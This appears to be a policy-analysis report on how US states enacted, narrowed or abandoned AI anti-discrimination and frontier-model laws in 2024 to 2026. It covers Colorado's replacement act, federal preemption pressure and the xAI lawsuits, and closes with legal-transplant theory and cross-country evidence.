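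Virginia's governor vetoed the bill even though observers considered it more business-friendly than Colorado's law (Davis Polk, 2025). Virginia was also competing with dozens of states that had no such law. The concessions to business also lost the bill support from those who wanted stronger protections. The privacy group EPIC opposed it because it thought the bill had too many exemptions to protect people (*Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation*, 2025).

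In Texas, Representative Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican, narrowed his own AI bill. HB 1709, which he filed in December 2024, would have required reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as Colorado's act did, and impact assessments from deployers. In March 2025 he filed a replacement, HB 149. Governor Greg Abbott signed it in June, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

HB 149 requires no impact assessments from private companies. It bans developing or deploying AI systems with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, but a disparate impact on a protected group is not enough to prove intent. If a lender's software refuses older applicants twice as often as younger ones, the state still has to show that the lender or developer intended it. The law also lets companies test AI products under relaxed rules.

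HB 149 covers anyone who develops or deploys an AI system in Texas, does business there, or makes a product that Texans use. A company that moved away but kept its Texas customers would still be covered. Texas is weak evidence of competition between states because its Republican legislature had other reasons to dislike a Colorado-style law, and the texts of the two bills do not show why Capriglione started again.

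### Connecticut's later bills

Connecticut state senator James Maroney, who had sponsored SB 2, tried again in 2025. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defined discrimination as "unlawful" treatment or impact, in nearly the same words as Colorado's law. Colorado may have borrowed the wording from Connecticut, and Connecticut may then have borrowed it back, but Maroney worked with legislators from many states and could have got it from any of them.

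The Senate passed the bill, but the House did not vote on it after Lamont threatened another veto. CT Mirror (2025) reports that he expected the bill to damage the state's technology sector. In News 12 Connecticut's *Thousands of bills didn’t pass this year*, Lamont said he feared a "patchwork quilt of regulations", with Connecticut "probably stricter and broader than most". He was concerned about how Connecticut compared with other states, so he might have accepted the same bill if more of them had passed similar ones.

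Lamont signed a different kind of law, SB 5, on 27 May 2026, according to Morrison Foerster (2026). The part derived from SB 2 covers only employment, leaving out housing, lending, insurance and other areas. Most of the law's 39 sections deal with other subjects, including companion chatbots, social media and labels for AI-generated content, and its title is now *An Act Concerning Online Safety*.

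From October 2027, employers must tell applicants and employees when they use AI as a substantial factor in decisions such as hiring and promotion. They must also disclose the tool's name and the kinds of personal data it uses. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* (2026) finds no requirement for bias audits or risk assessments. It also notes that a "substantial factor" is now one that "meaningfully alters" the outcome, a narrower test than Colorado's in 2024.

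Under SB 5, using an automated tool is no defence against a discrimination claim, but a court or the state's human rights commission may consider evidence that the employer tested the tool for bias. An employer that expects to be sued therefore has a reason to do voluntarily some of what SB 2 would have required.

### Two years of doubt in Colorado

Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat and former technology entrepreneur, signed Colorado's act "with reservations" on 17 May 2024. He told legislators in a letter that it created a "complex compliance regime", Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill* reported. MultiState quotes him as also being "concerned about the impact this law may have on an industry" he considered important to the state. He hoped for a federal law because differing state laws could "deter competition in an open market".

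The letter gave companies good reason to expect changes, and trade groups soon used it. A week later, a group of industry organisations told Polis that they shared his concern and that the law would harm Colorado businesses (AFSA, *SB24-205, Industry Concerns*, 2024). In June, Richards (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, said the signing statement "sounded more like a veto" and called it a cautionary tale for other states. Governors elsewhere could therefore learn about the law's political prospects well before it had any effects.

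Amendments failed in the 2025 regular session, so Polis called a special session in August. He wanted legislators to "reduce the fiscal and negative economic impact", according to *Amendments move Colorado AI Act's focus from risk to transparency* (Duball, 2026). The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025) would originally have replaced the 2024 provisions with new ones. Legislators could not agree and used the bill only to delay the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

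The 2024 act had set up a task force to review the law. After the special session, Polis replaced the task force with his own working group, whose aims included "ensuring that Colorado is not left on an island." By then Youngkin had vetoed Virginia's bill, Texas had passed its narrower law, and Connecticut's bill had failed twice. Colorado was isolated partly because other governors did not want their states to be the only ones with such a law.

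The working group released its proposal in mid-March 2026, and the legislature adopted it nearly word for word as SB 26-189, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon. Polis signed it on 14 May, and it is due to apply from 1 January 2027. A spokesperson said the law would help make Colorado "a top state for innovation and entrepreneurship". Besides competition, the state faced legal pressure, because Elon Musk's company xAI had sued to block the 2024 act and the US Justice Department had moved to join the case.

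Senator Robert Rodriguez led the work on both laws. "It's not as comprehensive and I am not happy with that," he said of the second, though he thought it might be a good sign that nobody was entirely happy.

### What SB 26-189 changed

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaced the whole 2024 act. It drops the term "high-risk AI system" and regulates "automated decision-making technology" instead.

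| Provision | 2024 act | 2026 replacement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duty of care | Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | None |
| Impact assessments | Yearly, and after substantial changes | None |
| Risk-management programme | Required of deployers | None |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | None |
| Developer's documents for deployers | Uses, limits, training data, testing for bias and steps taken against it | Uses, limits, training data and instructions |
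| Notice before a decision | Notice with a description of the system and its purpose | Short notice, which can be a public posting or link |
| After an adverse decision | Main reasons, the AI's role, and the type and source of data | The decision and the AI's role within 30 days; data details on request |
| Human review | Appeal, with human review if technically feasible | Review by a trained person who can override the decision, if commercially reasonable |
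| Contracts that shift liability for discrimination | No ban | Void in most cases |

Four duties disappeared, and the notices and documents became less detailed. Human review became stricter in that the reviewer must now consider the underlying evidence and may not simply defer to the software, but weaker in that a company can refuse a review that would cost too much to be commercially reasonable.

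The new act covers more kinds of technology than the old one, which applied to systems that infer how to produce an output. It covers almost any computation on personal data that helps someone decide about a person. A simple points formula for ranking tenants could now be covered, even if nobody would call it AI. The act exempts calculators, basic spreadsheets, advertising, fraud prevention and several other uses.

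Law firms disagree about whether software must now play a larger or smaller role in a decision for the act to apply. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) argues that the threshold may be lower because any nontrivial factor can count. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes the scope as significantly narrower.

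The text partly supports the narrower reading because it adds a second condition, that the output must also affect the outcome. If a recruiter read an applicant's software score but ignored it, the 2024 act would probably have applied because the score was capable of changing the decision. The new act probably wouldn't apply unless the score shaped the process in some other way. The attorney general can settle much of this by defining "materially influence" in rules.

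The replacement act's clearest expansion is into banking. The 2024 act exempted many banks and credit unions because federal law already regulated them, and Goodwin notes that the new act removes those exemptions. Lenders can, however, satisfy Colorado's law with a notice that federal credit law already requires, if it contains the necessary information.

Other regulated sectors did better under the new act. Holland & Knight (2026) points to accommodations for health care, insurance and education that were missing or less developed in the 2024 act. Health-care organisations under the federal privacy law HIPAA are exempt from most duties, except in employment decisions and some decisions on financial assistance. Insurers that follow Colorado's existing rules on algorithms are treated as complying with the new act in their insurance business. The act also no longer covers legal services, and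 it covers housing only for the lease or purchase of homes.

The protected group has grown to include people from other states when a company evaluates their access to an opportunity in Colorado, such as a Texan applying for a job in Denver. The act still applies mainly to companies that do business in Colorado, but its health-care exemption covers only providers that operate from a location in the state. A telemedicine company with no Colorado site therefore has more duties than a Denver hospital, and could reduce them by moving into Colorado.

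### Whether companies left

None of the governors' statements quoted here names a company that left or cites a study of how many would. Youngkin's veto message mentions 10,000 new startups and hundreds of millions of dollars in growth, but these figures describe Virginia's economy before the bill and do not show what the bill would have changed. National Law Review's *Virginia’s Governor Vetos AI Bill* (2025) gives a compliance cost of nearly $30 million in its summary of the veto. That figure is not in the governor's message, and a cost estimate would not show how many companies would move.

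The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) urged Youngkin to veto the bill partly because nobody had properly studied its effect on smaller businesses. That was a fair reason to ask for a study, but it also means the predicted harm to those businesses was largely a guess.

Colorado's experience cannot show whether enforcing the 2024 act would have driven companies away, because the act never applied. Companies could still have left or avoided the state in anticipation, and a researcher could look for this by comparing AI startups and job advertisements in Colorado with those in similar states after May 2024. But the governor asked for a softer law on the day he signed the act, so companies had reason to wait. Finding no exodus would therefore not show that an enforced law was harmless, and a decline would be hard to attribute to the act because other things also affected technology companies in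 those years.

The cuts offer some indirect evidence that relocation was not Colorado's main fear. If it had been, legislators would have concentrated on easing the duties of software developers, which can move fairly easily. They did reduce those duties, but they also cut requirements for impact assessments and risk-management programmes, which fell on deployers, including landlords, schools and local employers that could hardly leave the state. A simpler explanation for those cuts is that many organisations within Colorado disliked the cost and had two years to object.

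Fear that companies would withhold products fits the cuts better than fear that they would move. A small vendor might decide that Colorado customers were not worth the paperwork, leaving local employers with fewer tools. Youngkin raised a similar concern about the availability of technology. Withholding products is more plausible than relocating when a law's reach depends on where a company sells, not where it is based, although nobody in these debates measured either risk.

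The 2024 act would have burdened some small companies more than others. It exempted many deployers with fewer than 50 employees from its heaviest duties, such as impact assessments, but had no similar exemption for developers. A ten-person startup that sold hiring software would still have had to document its testing for bias.

### A gutted law or a workable one

EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) criticises SB 26-189 for removing many important safety and testing requirements and exempting many of the organisations most likely to use these systems. People who suffer a violation cannot sue under the act itself, because only the attorney general can enforce it.

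The loss of testing matters because discrimination by software is often visible only across many decisions. Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs, half of them over 50, and the software advances 100 of the younger applicants but only 50 of the older ones. Each of the 450 rejected older applicants could ask for a human review, and each reviewer could find nothing obviously wrong with the file. The disparity is visible only when someone compares the two groups. The 2024 act would have required the employer to check every year that the system was not discriminating, but the new one lets the employer decide whether to check.

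Supporters consider the replacement more practical. Brittany Morris Saunders, who heads the Colorado Technology Association and served on the working group, told Duball that it was "a more workable approach" for startups, employers and others. A company can tell more easily whether it has sent a notice within 30 days than whether it has taken reasonable care. The 2024 assessments also had a weakness, because deployers could write them themselves and a poor one might have protected nobody.

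Goodwin goes further and argues that the new act is "far from gutting" the earlier protections because of its liability rules. Under existing discrimination law, courts must now divide fault between the developer and the deployer, and neither can use a contract to make the other pay for its own discrimination. Both therefore have a reason to test their systems and keep evidence that they did.

Liability could lead large employers to test their systems, because they already expect discrimination suits. It seems less likely to persuade a small landlord who has never faced one. Rejected applicants must also suspect discrimination before they sue, and they will learn from the new notices that software played a part, but not how it treats people like them. Liability may bring back some of the testing, but probably not for every system the 2024 act would have covered.

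EPIC has the better argument on prevention, because companies no longer have any duty to look for discrimination before someone complains. The supporters' best reply is that the stricter law might never have applied. Legislators had already postponed it once, the governor wanted it changed, and a court had paused enforcement while xAI's case continued. People may therefore benefit more from a weaker law they can use than from a stricter one that keeps being delayed.

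That reply depends on someone enforcing the weaker law. SB 26-189 gives Colorado's Department of Law $46,190 for the fiscal year that includes the law's first six months, on the assumption that the department will need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

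## Federal pressure on state AI laws

Colorado's legislators replaced their AI Act while the US Justice Department was opposing it in court, five months after President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. Joseph Dunne, writing for the GW Regulatory Studies Center, credits the order with rolling back or narrowing legislation in several states, including Colorado, Utah and Texas. His account would make the order a strong case of coercion, but the dates fit it well only in Utah, partly in Colorado, and not at all in Texas.

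Congress can stop state laws by preempting them, but a president cannot do this alone. An executive order gives instructions to federal agencies, which can override state law only if Congress has already given them the power. A president can still make a state law harder to pass or keep. Federal lawyers can sue, agencies can withhold grants, and officials can call state legislators of their own party. The prospect of preemption also gives legislators less reason to spend a session on a bill.

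### Two failed attempts in Congress

In June 2025, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, tried to put a moratorium on state AI laws into that year's budget bill, as Jung recounts in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026). The moratorium would have displaced all state AI laws except generally applicable ones, such as fraud laws that also cover AI. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock writes that it would have replaced them with "essentially nothing". The Senate removed the moratorium in July by 99 votes to 1.

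Forty state attorneys general, including Colorado's Phil Weiser, had opposed Republican plans for a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, according to EPIC. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, supported the plans, so he wanted federal limits on these laws before any federal agency had threatened his state.

Republican leaders tried again in late 2025, this time through the annual defence bill, and failed again. Both times they attached preemption to a large bill that Congress was likely to pass for other reasons, which could have spared them a separate vote. An opinion article in Deseret News (2026) noted that Trump turned to an executive order only after both attempts had failed.

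### Executive Order 14365

Trump signed the order on 11 December 2025. It set a deadline of 11 March 2026 for most of the work, and Jung found that only the Justice Department met it.

| Part of the order | Purpose | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Justice Department task force | Challenge state AI laws in court | Began on 9 January 2026 and joined a case against Colorado in April |
| Commerce Department list | Identify "onerous" state laws | Still unpublished in late June 2026 |
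| Funding condition | Deny some broadband money to states with such laws | Commerce postponed its guidance in March; no state was known to have lost money by June |
| Federal Communications Commission proceeding | Consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard that overrides state laws | On hold in June because it depends on Commerce's list |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) statement | Explain when federal consumer law overrides state AI laws | Proposed in mid-2026 and still only a proposal in November |

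The communications commission's proceeding is the part of the order aimed most directly at frontier laws, which consist largely of reporting and disclosure duties. The order made the proceeding wait for Commerce's list, so one late document could hold up two other parts of the order.

The funding condition applies to the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment programme, which helps states extend internet access. The order targets the programme's "non-deployment" money, which does not go toward building networks. In March 2026, the agency in charge postponed guidance on how states could spend $21 billion of this money and which states might be ineligible, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). The agency's head told Congress in June that guidance would come "this summer", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband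 funds still on hold* (2026). It was still unclear how Commerce would enforce the AI condition, according to Stateside's *Broadband Funding Advances, Digital Equity Returns*.

A threat like this can deter legislators before anyone carries it out. If fifty states shared $21 billion equally, each would have about $420 million at stake. A legislature that saw a 10 percent chance of losing its share would face an expected loss of $42 million, which is a lot to risk for one AI bill. Without the list, legislators cannot tell which bills would put their state's share at risk. Cautious ones may avoid more bills than the list would have covered, while others may decide that the administration will not act.

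Some evidence suggests the threat worked in Virginia. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that it influenced legislators there to hold back on AI bills, even though Commerce had missed its deadline. Virginia had a Democratic governor and legislature, so the legislators were probably worried about the money rather than about offending a Republican president.

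A state can also take federal money and dispute the conditions. California did this in November 2026 with $1.4 billion in broadband funding, telling the Commerce Department that the grant terms were vague and did not override state laws. *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the administration gave the objection little weight. The dispute may be unrelated to AI laws, but a state facing the AI condition could respond the same way.

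The FTC's proposal relies on the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the commission would pursue companies that distort their systems' outputs to serve undisclosed objectives. Trump's order had asked the commission to explain how the ban preempts state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs". On the administration's theory, if a state made a lender adjust software that rejects too many older applicants, the adjusted results could deceive consumers, so the lender could not obey both state and federal law.

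EPIC (2026) replied that complying with such a law is not deceptive and that the FTC has no authority to preempt state laws. The theory also covers only "undisclosed" adjustments, so a lender that told consumers about the adjustment could apparently satisfy both governments. It hardly applies to audits, incident reports or published safety frameworks, which don't require a model to give different answers. In Stateline's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026), the consultant Noah Kenney describes the proposal's real effect as "signaling and pressure, not legal preemption". The proposal criticised Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed.

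### White House pressure on Utah and Florida

The White House had more success with a one-sentence memo against Utah's HB 286, the Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act, introduced by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia. The bill would have required frontier AI companies to publish safety and child-protection plans, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The Washington Examiner opinion article *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026) adds that it covered incident reports and whistleblower protection but created no new agency and no private right to sue. A House committee supported the bill unanimously.

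On 12 February 2026, the White House sent its memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), to Kirk Cullimore, the state Senate's majority leader, who had earlier sponsored Utah's privacy law. The memo calls the bill "unfixable" and contrary to "the Administration's AI Agenda", but gives no reasons. Officials had also spoken to Fiefia several times and told him no changes would help, according to Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*.

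The House then held the bill without a floor vote. Fiefia blamed the memo in NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026), and PYMNTS also concluded that the letter had its intended effect. Fiefia has a stake in the matter, but the order of events supports his account. Utah News Dispatch's *White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations advance* shows that other AI bills continued to advance, so Utah's legislators had not simply lost interest in regulating AI.

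It is less clear what consequence the legislators feared. The memo did not mention lawsuits or funding. They may have worried about losing broadband money under the December order, or they may not have wanted to defy a president of their own party. The bill stalled either way, but the second motive is closer to party loyalty than to coercion in the usual sense.

The order's exception for child safety (KUER, 2026) did not save HB 286. Officials had told Fiefia that no change would be enough, which apparently ruled out even cutting the bill down to its child-protection plans, the part that the exception most clearly covered. The bill's Senate sponsor, Michael McKell, said that the White House had national security concerns but did not explain them.

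MultiState also lists Florida as a state where the administration pressured Republican allies. Utah's case is better documented, with a dated memo, a bill that stalled soon afterwards, and a sponsor who blames the memo for the stall.

### Lawsuits against Colorado and Minnesota

Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado on 9 April 2026 to block its 2024 AI Act. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* lists six constitutional claims, including one that the law violated free speech by forcing developers to promote the state's views on contested subjects. Two weeks later, the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case. The department argued that the act denied people equal protection because the act required companies to prevent unintentional disparities between groups but exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

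Trump's order named only one state AI law, Colorado's, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) describes the Justice Department's intervention in xAI's challenge as the administration's first use of litigation to limit state AI regulation.

Colorado Attorney General Weiser joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to suspend its deadlines because legislators might soon replace the law. On 27 April, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung barred enforcement until the court had ruled on a request for a preliminary injunction, which xAI had yet to file in its final form. The state also could not penalise violations that occurred up to 14 days after that ruling. Jung counts the case as a win for the federal task force and writes that the court "fully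 blocked enforcement". This overstates the ruling, because the state had agreed to the pause and the judge did not decide whether the act was constitutional.

Even so, the pause changed the bargaining in Colorado's legislature. Before the pause, the stricter act would have applied from 30 June if legislators failed to agree on a replacement, so its supporters could refuse a weak deal and still get the law they wanted. Afterwards, refusing would have left them with a law that the state could not enforce for some time.

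*Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that the case was still open in October 2026 and that enforcement remained suspended while the attorney general prepared rules for the replacement act. The replacement act removed many of the provisions that xAI had challenged, so the company may have little left to sue over.

A second suit has so far achieved less. On 27 July, xAI challenged a Minnesota ban on "nudification" tools, which turn ordinary images of people into realistic intimate ones. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Justice Department filed in support of the company. The court refused to block the law on 31 July and again on 4 September. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* explains that the court relied mainly on the company's delay in suing and did not consider whether xAI was likely to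 win its free speech claim. The company appealed, but the ban had already taken effect on 1 August.

Lawsuits are a slow way to stop states from regulating AI. Jung points out that each lawsuit can challenge only one law and that plaintiffs must prove a constitutional violation. The Justice Department relied on a private company to bring the Colorado case, and Jung expects the department to have more difficulty suing alone.

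### Which states changed course

The order could not have caused Texas to narrow its law, because Texas did so before the order was issued.

| State | What the state did | Timing | Likely effect of federal pressure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Texas | Sponsor replaced his broad bill; governor signed the narrower one | March and June 2025, before the order | None from the order |
| Utah | House held HB 286 without a floor vote | Soon after the memo of February 2026 | Killed the bill |
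| Virginia | Legislators held back on AI bills | 2026 session, after the funding threat | Discouraged some legislation |
| Colorado | Governor's working group published a narrower law, which the legislature adopted | March to May 2026; the group's text came before xAI's suit | Paused the old law; little sign that it changed the new one |
| California | Kept SB 53, which took effect | January 2026, after the order | None visible |
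| New York | Governor signed the RAISE Act | Eight days after the order | None visible |
| Illinois | Enacted a frontier law with audits | July 2026 | None visible |

Colorado is the hardest case to judge. The legislature adopted the working group's March text almost word for word, so a lawsuit filed in April can have had little influence on its content. The order came before that text, but Polis had been seeking changes since he signed the original act, so he didn't need much coercion. Federal pressure may have helped him persuade reluctant legislators, and the court's pause made keeping the original act a weaker alternative for them. But the main cuts reflect what he and local businesses had wanted for two years.

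New York also weakened its law after the order, through amendments that Governor Hochul had demanded. But she asked for California's text, which was unlikely to satisfy an administration that opposed state frontier rules in Utah. She could have vetoed the bill if she had wanted to yield to federal pressure.

Republicans in the Illinois House backed SB 315 even though the White House had opposed a similar bill in Utah, which shows the limits of party pressure. The Illinois bill's sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed Trump's threat, telling the Associated Press that "we're pretty independent", as Levy reported. State legislators across the country introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025.

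The number of bills is a poor measure of federal pressure, though, because it leaves out bills that legislators decided not to introduce and doesn't show changes in subject. Tyler Thompson, a lawyer who tracks technology law, told Stateline that he expected the federal campaign to push states toward narrower subjects with bipartisan support, such as deepfakes and children's safety. States were already moving that way after their governors blocked broader bills, so it would be difficult to tell how much of the shift was due to the federal campaign.

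### Bargaining over a federal law

In March 2026, the White House published a framework that asked Congress to preempt state AI laws imposing "undue burdens". Jung sees this as a shift in strategy from executive action back to Congress. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released one draft bill that month, which would override conflicting state laws.

The bipartisan draft of the Great American AI Act followed in June. For three years, it would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. It defines development as what a developer does before deployment, including choosing training objectives, training or fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it is safe enough to deploy. It would not block generally applicable laws or laws on activities after deployment.

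The draft's sponsors and critics disagree about how much state law it would displace. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a document from Representative Trahan's office listing a California law on training-data summaries and part of another on content watermarks. The document says that the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", with state attorneys general keeping the power to enforce the federal standards. In practice, this means that those state laws would be preempted but their duties would continue under federal law.

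Bullock thinks the clause would reach further. Courts could read "specifically regulating" to cover only laws that name AI development as their subject (a facial test) or any law that in effect controls development (a functional test). Bullock expects courts to prefer the functional test because otherwise states could avoid preemption by careful drafting. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from certain pigs because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law barred states from doing.

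The choice of test could determine whether many child-safety laws survive. Suppose a state bars chatbot companies from letting their products encourage self-harm, and a company can comply only by retraining its model. The law regulates a product already in use, so it would survive a facial test, but a court using a functional test might strike it down. Bullock is unsure whether such laws would survive.

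Bullock also expects the clause to preempt Colorado's replacement act and Texas's 2025 law, though both are narrower than what legislators first proposed. The draft therefore gives states less incentive to soften their laws, because Congress would override the softer versions too.

The draft quickly drew opposition. A House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", and Anthropic wanted any preemption "construed narrowly".

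By September, Cruz, Senate majority leader John Thune and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a stricter bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the bill would override state AI laws and give developers of the most advanced models a duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators had not published a text, and they still disagreed about how much power the government should have and who should run the safety tests.

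The main provisions of SB 1047 that California dropped after the veto were a duty of care and a ban on unsafe releases. New York dropped its own ban on unreasonably risky deployments. If enacted as reported, the Senate bill would restore both duties in a stronger form, with a federal agency able to stop a release. It would also displace the state laws that left those duties out.

Federal negotiators have had to offer more in return for preemption. In 2025, Cruz proposed a moratorium with almost nothing in its place and lost 99 to 1. The June 2026 draft included most of the states' frontier duties and a licensing system for auditors, and the September plan added a power to block models. The state laws probably contributed to this, since Democrats would find it hard to support a federal bill that requires less than California already does. New evidence of danger probably contributed too, such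 as Mythos's hacking abilities, which had moved Trahan.

House plans in November 2026 would set a federal floor that states could exceed, whereas the June draft would set a temporary ceiling on rules for model development. Under the House plans, Illinois could keep its audits even if Congress required only disclosure.

Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early December 2026. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold both chambers from January 2027. That probably makes a federal floor more likely, although Trump could veto one and some Democrats have also supported a single federal standard.

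### The case for one national standard

Trump mainly argues that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies in a race with China. Frontier models suit national rules better than most products do because a developer normally trains one model for the whole country. A state that requires changes to the model therefore affects users everywhere, including in states whose legislators rejected the same rule.

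Bullock makes a different argument, that federal agencies have far more staff and technical knowledge than a state government, and that serious regulation of advanced AI would involve national security. A federal agency could also set detailed standards for audits and safety frameworks, which the state laws mostly leave vague. Without a proper statute, federal officials improvise, as in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model. In practice, this forced the company to withdraw the model from the public.

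The states' best reply is that Congress has repeatedly failed to write such a statute. Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that state lawmakers had been a "backstop" while Congress stalled, and that the June draft would turn a floor into a ceiling. A three-year ban would also cover a period in which AI may change a lot. Bullock expects states to pass laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029 that would have been politically unrealistic in 2026. The draft would block those on model development before anyone knew what they needed to address.

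The complaint about fifty different rules is also weakest for frontier AI laws, which the June draft would preempt the most. A developer can already largely comply with all three states' laws at once. State rules on AI in hiring, lending and housing differ much more, but the draft would leave many of them in place because they govern how organisations use AI after deployment.

The expertise argument is stronger, but it supports a federal law with real duties, which the 2025 moratorium lacked, and it doesn't require broad preemption. Bullock favours a narrower exchange, in which Congress would displace state frontier rules on transparency, audits and incident reports only if it enacted strong federal versions. Developers would have one set of frontier rules, and states could still respond to harms that Congress had not addressed.

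## Borrowing across national borders

New York and Illinois could reuse California's wording easily because the three states share a language, a federal constitution and a common-law tradition. A legislature that borrows from another country usually lacks some of these advantages. Legal scholars have argued since the 1970s about how much of a rule stays the same when another country adopts it. Their disagreement bears on what other countries can borrow from two measures that failed in 2025, one in Canada and one in the European Union.

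### Whether a rule can move

In *Legal Transplants*, the legal historian Alan Watson (1974) challenged the belief that a society's laws are closely connected to the society. One of his examples is the rules on married couples' property, which passed from the Visigoths into the law of the Iberian peninsula, from Spain to California, and from California to other western states, although these societies had little else in common. Watson thought that most legal change comes from borrowing of this kind, and that Western countries could fairly easily share a single basic code of private law.

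Pierre Legrand, in *A impossibilidade de “transplantes jurídicos”*, a Portuguese translation of an essay he published in 1997, argues that laws cannot be transplanted from one country to another. He holds that a rule consists of words and a meaning, and that the meaning depends partly on the schooling, language and legal training of the people who interpret it, so a foreign court will give the same words a different meaning. In a passage that Jamieson, a law lecturer in New Zealand, quotes in English, Legrand concludes that a country can import only "literally, a meaningless form of words".

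The two disagree partly about definitions. Transplants are common if a rule is just its text, but impossible if it includes everything its first interpreters understood by it. Watson never thought that a borrowed rule would work exactly as it had at home. Evidence could settle only how much a rule's effects change when it is borrowed.

They also differ on whether those changes matter to anyone but scholars. Watson discusses a former member of the Scottish Law Commission who found that English and Scottish lawyers working on a common law of contract thought in opposite ways, even about what seemed to be common ground. Watson considers this too academic, because practising lawyers and businesspeople notice only differences in the rules.

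Teubner (1998), in *Legal Irritants*, argues that a rule borrowed from another legal system changes along with the law around it, rather than simply succeeding or failing. His example is the duty of good faith, which a European directive on unfair consumer contracts brought into British law in the 1990s. British judges had earlier called a similar duty "inherently repugnant to the adversarial position of the parties" in a negotiation. Teubner expected that British courts would have to work out a new meaning for the duty, rather than reject it or adopt its continental form. He expected the surrounding law to change as well, so a directive meant to unify European contract law would create new differences.

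Teubner also points out that many legal transfers between Western countries have been quick and smooth, which is hard to explain on Legrand's account. He argues against Watson that countries usually borrow rules under outside pressure, and that this pressure helps explain what happens to the rule afterwards. Britain, for example, had to adopt the good-faith duty as a member of the European Union, whatever its judges thought of it.

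Numerical rules in an AI law, such as a 15-day deadline or a threshold of 10^26 operations, should move between countries more easily than standards such as "reasonable care" and "material harm", because they leave courts little to interpret. A court in a country without the same case law may read the standards quite differently. Watson's view therefore fits a statute's numbers better, and Legrand's and Teubner's views fit its standards better.

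### Evidence from 49 countries

Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard (2001), in *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect*, tested whether the way a country received its law affects how well its legal institutions work. They classed ten of 49 countries as origins, which had largely developed their own legal systems, and 39 as transplants. They divided the transplants into 11 receptive and 28 unreceptive countries. A receptive country either had adapted the foreign law to local conditions or had a population that already knew the law's basic principles.

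Japan counts as receptive because its drafters compared French and German models and left room for local custom. Colombia doesn't, because it copied Spain's 1829 commercial code almost blindly, and its few changes seem to have been accidental. For example, it dropped the requirement that the state approve new corporations while most of Europe still had one, then introduced it later in the century, after most other countries had relaxed theirs.

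The outcome was an index of "legality", which combines survey ratings of the courts, the rule of law, corruption, and the risks that a government will seize property or break contracts. After dropping variables that made no significant difference, Berkowitz and colleagues estimated

$$L = a - 3.017\,U - 2.060\,F + 4.271\,M$$

Here $L$ is legality and $a$ is a constant. $U$ equals 1 for an unreceptive transplant, $F$ equals 1 for a country with French-style law, and $M$ equals 1 for a member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. An unreceptive transplant scored 0.7 standard deviations lower than a comparable country. Receptive transplants did about as well as origin countries.

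Each additional point of legality was associated with a rise of 0.329 in the logarithm of national income per person. The 3.017-point drop in legality for an unreceptive transplant therefore corresponds to a fall of about 0.99 in that logarithm, or an income about 63 percent lower. By this estimate, Colombia's income per person in 1994 would have been about $3,785 instead of $1,400 if it had received its law differently.

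The result held when doubtful cases, such as Mexico, Spain and the United States, were reclassified, and when a different set of legality ratings was used. In the same study, a country's written protections for shareholders and creditors were almost unrelated to whether it was an origin, a receptive transplant or an unreceptive one. Countries with equally good laws on paper could therefore have very different institutions.

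The causal claim is weaker than it looks from the numbers. Receptive transplants include former British colonies where settlers brought English law, and those places differed from other colonies in many ways besides their law. Only four of the 28 unreceptive transplants belonged to the OECD, compared with 18 of the other 21 countries, so membership also overlaps heavily with the main variable. Berkowitz and colleagues think unreceptive transplantation may have kept countries out of the OECD. If so, controlling for membership removes part of the effect they wanted to measure.

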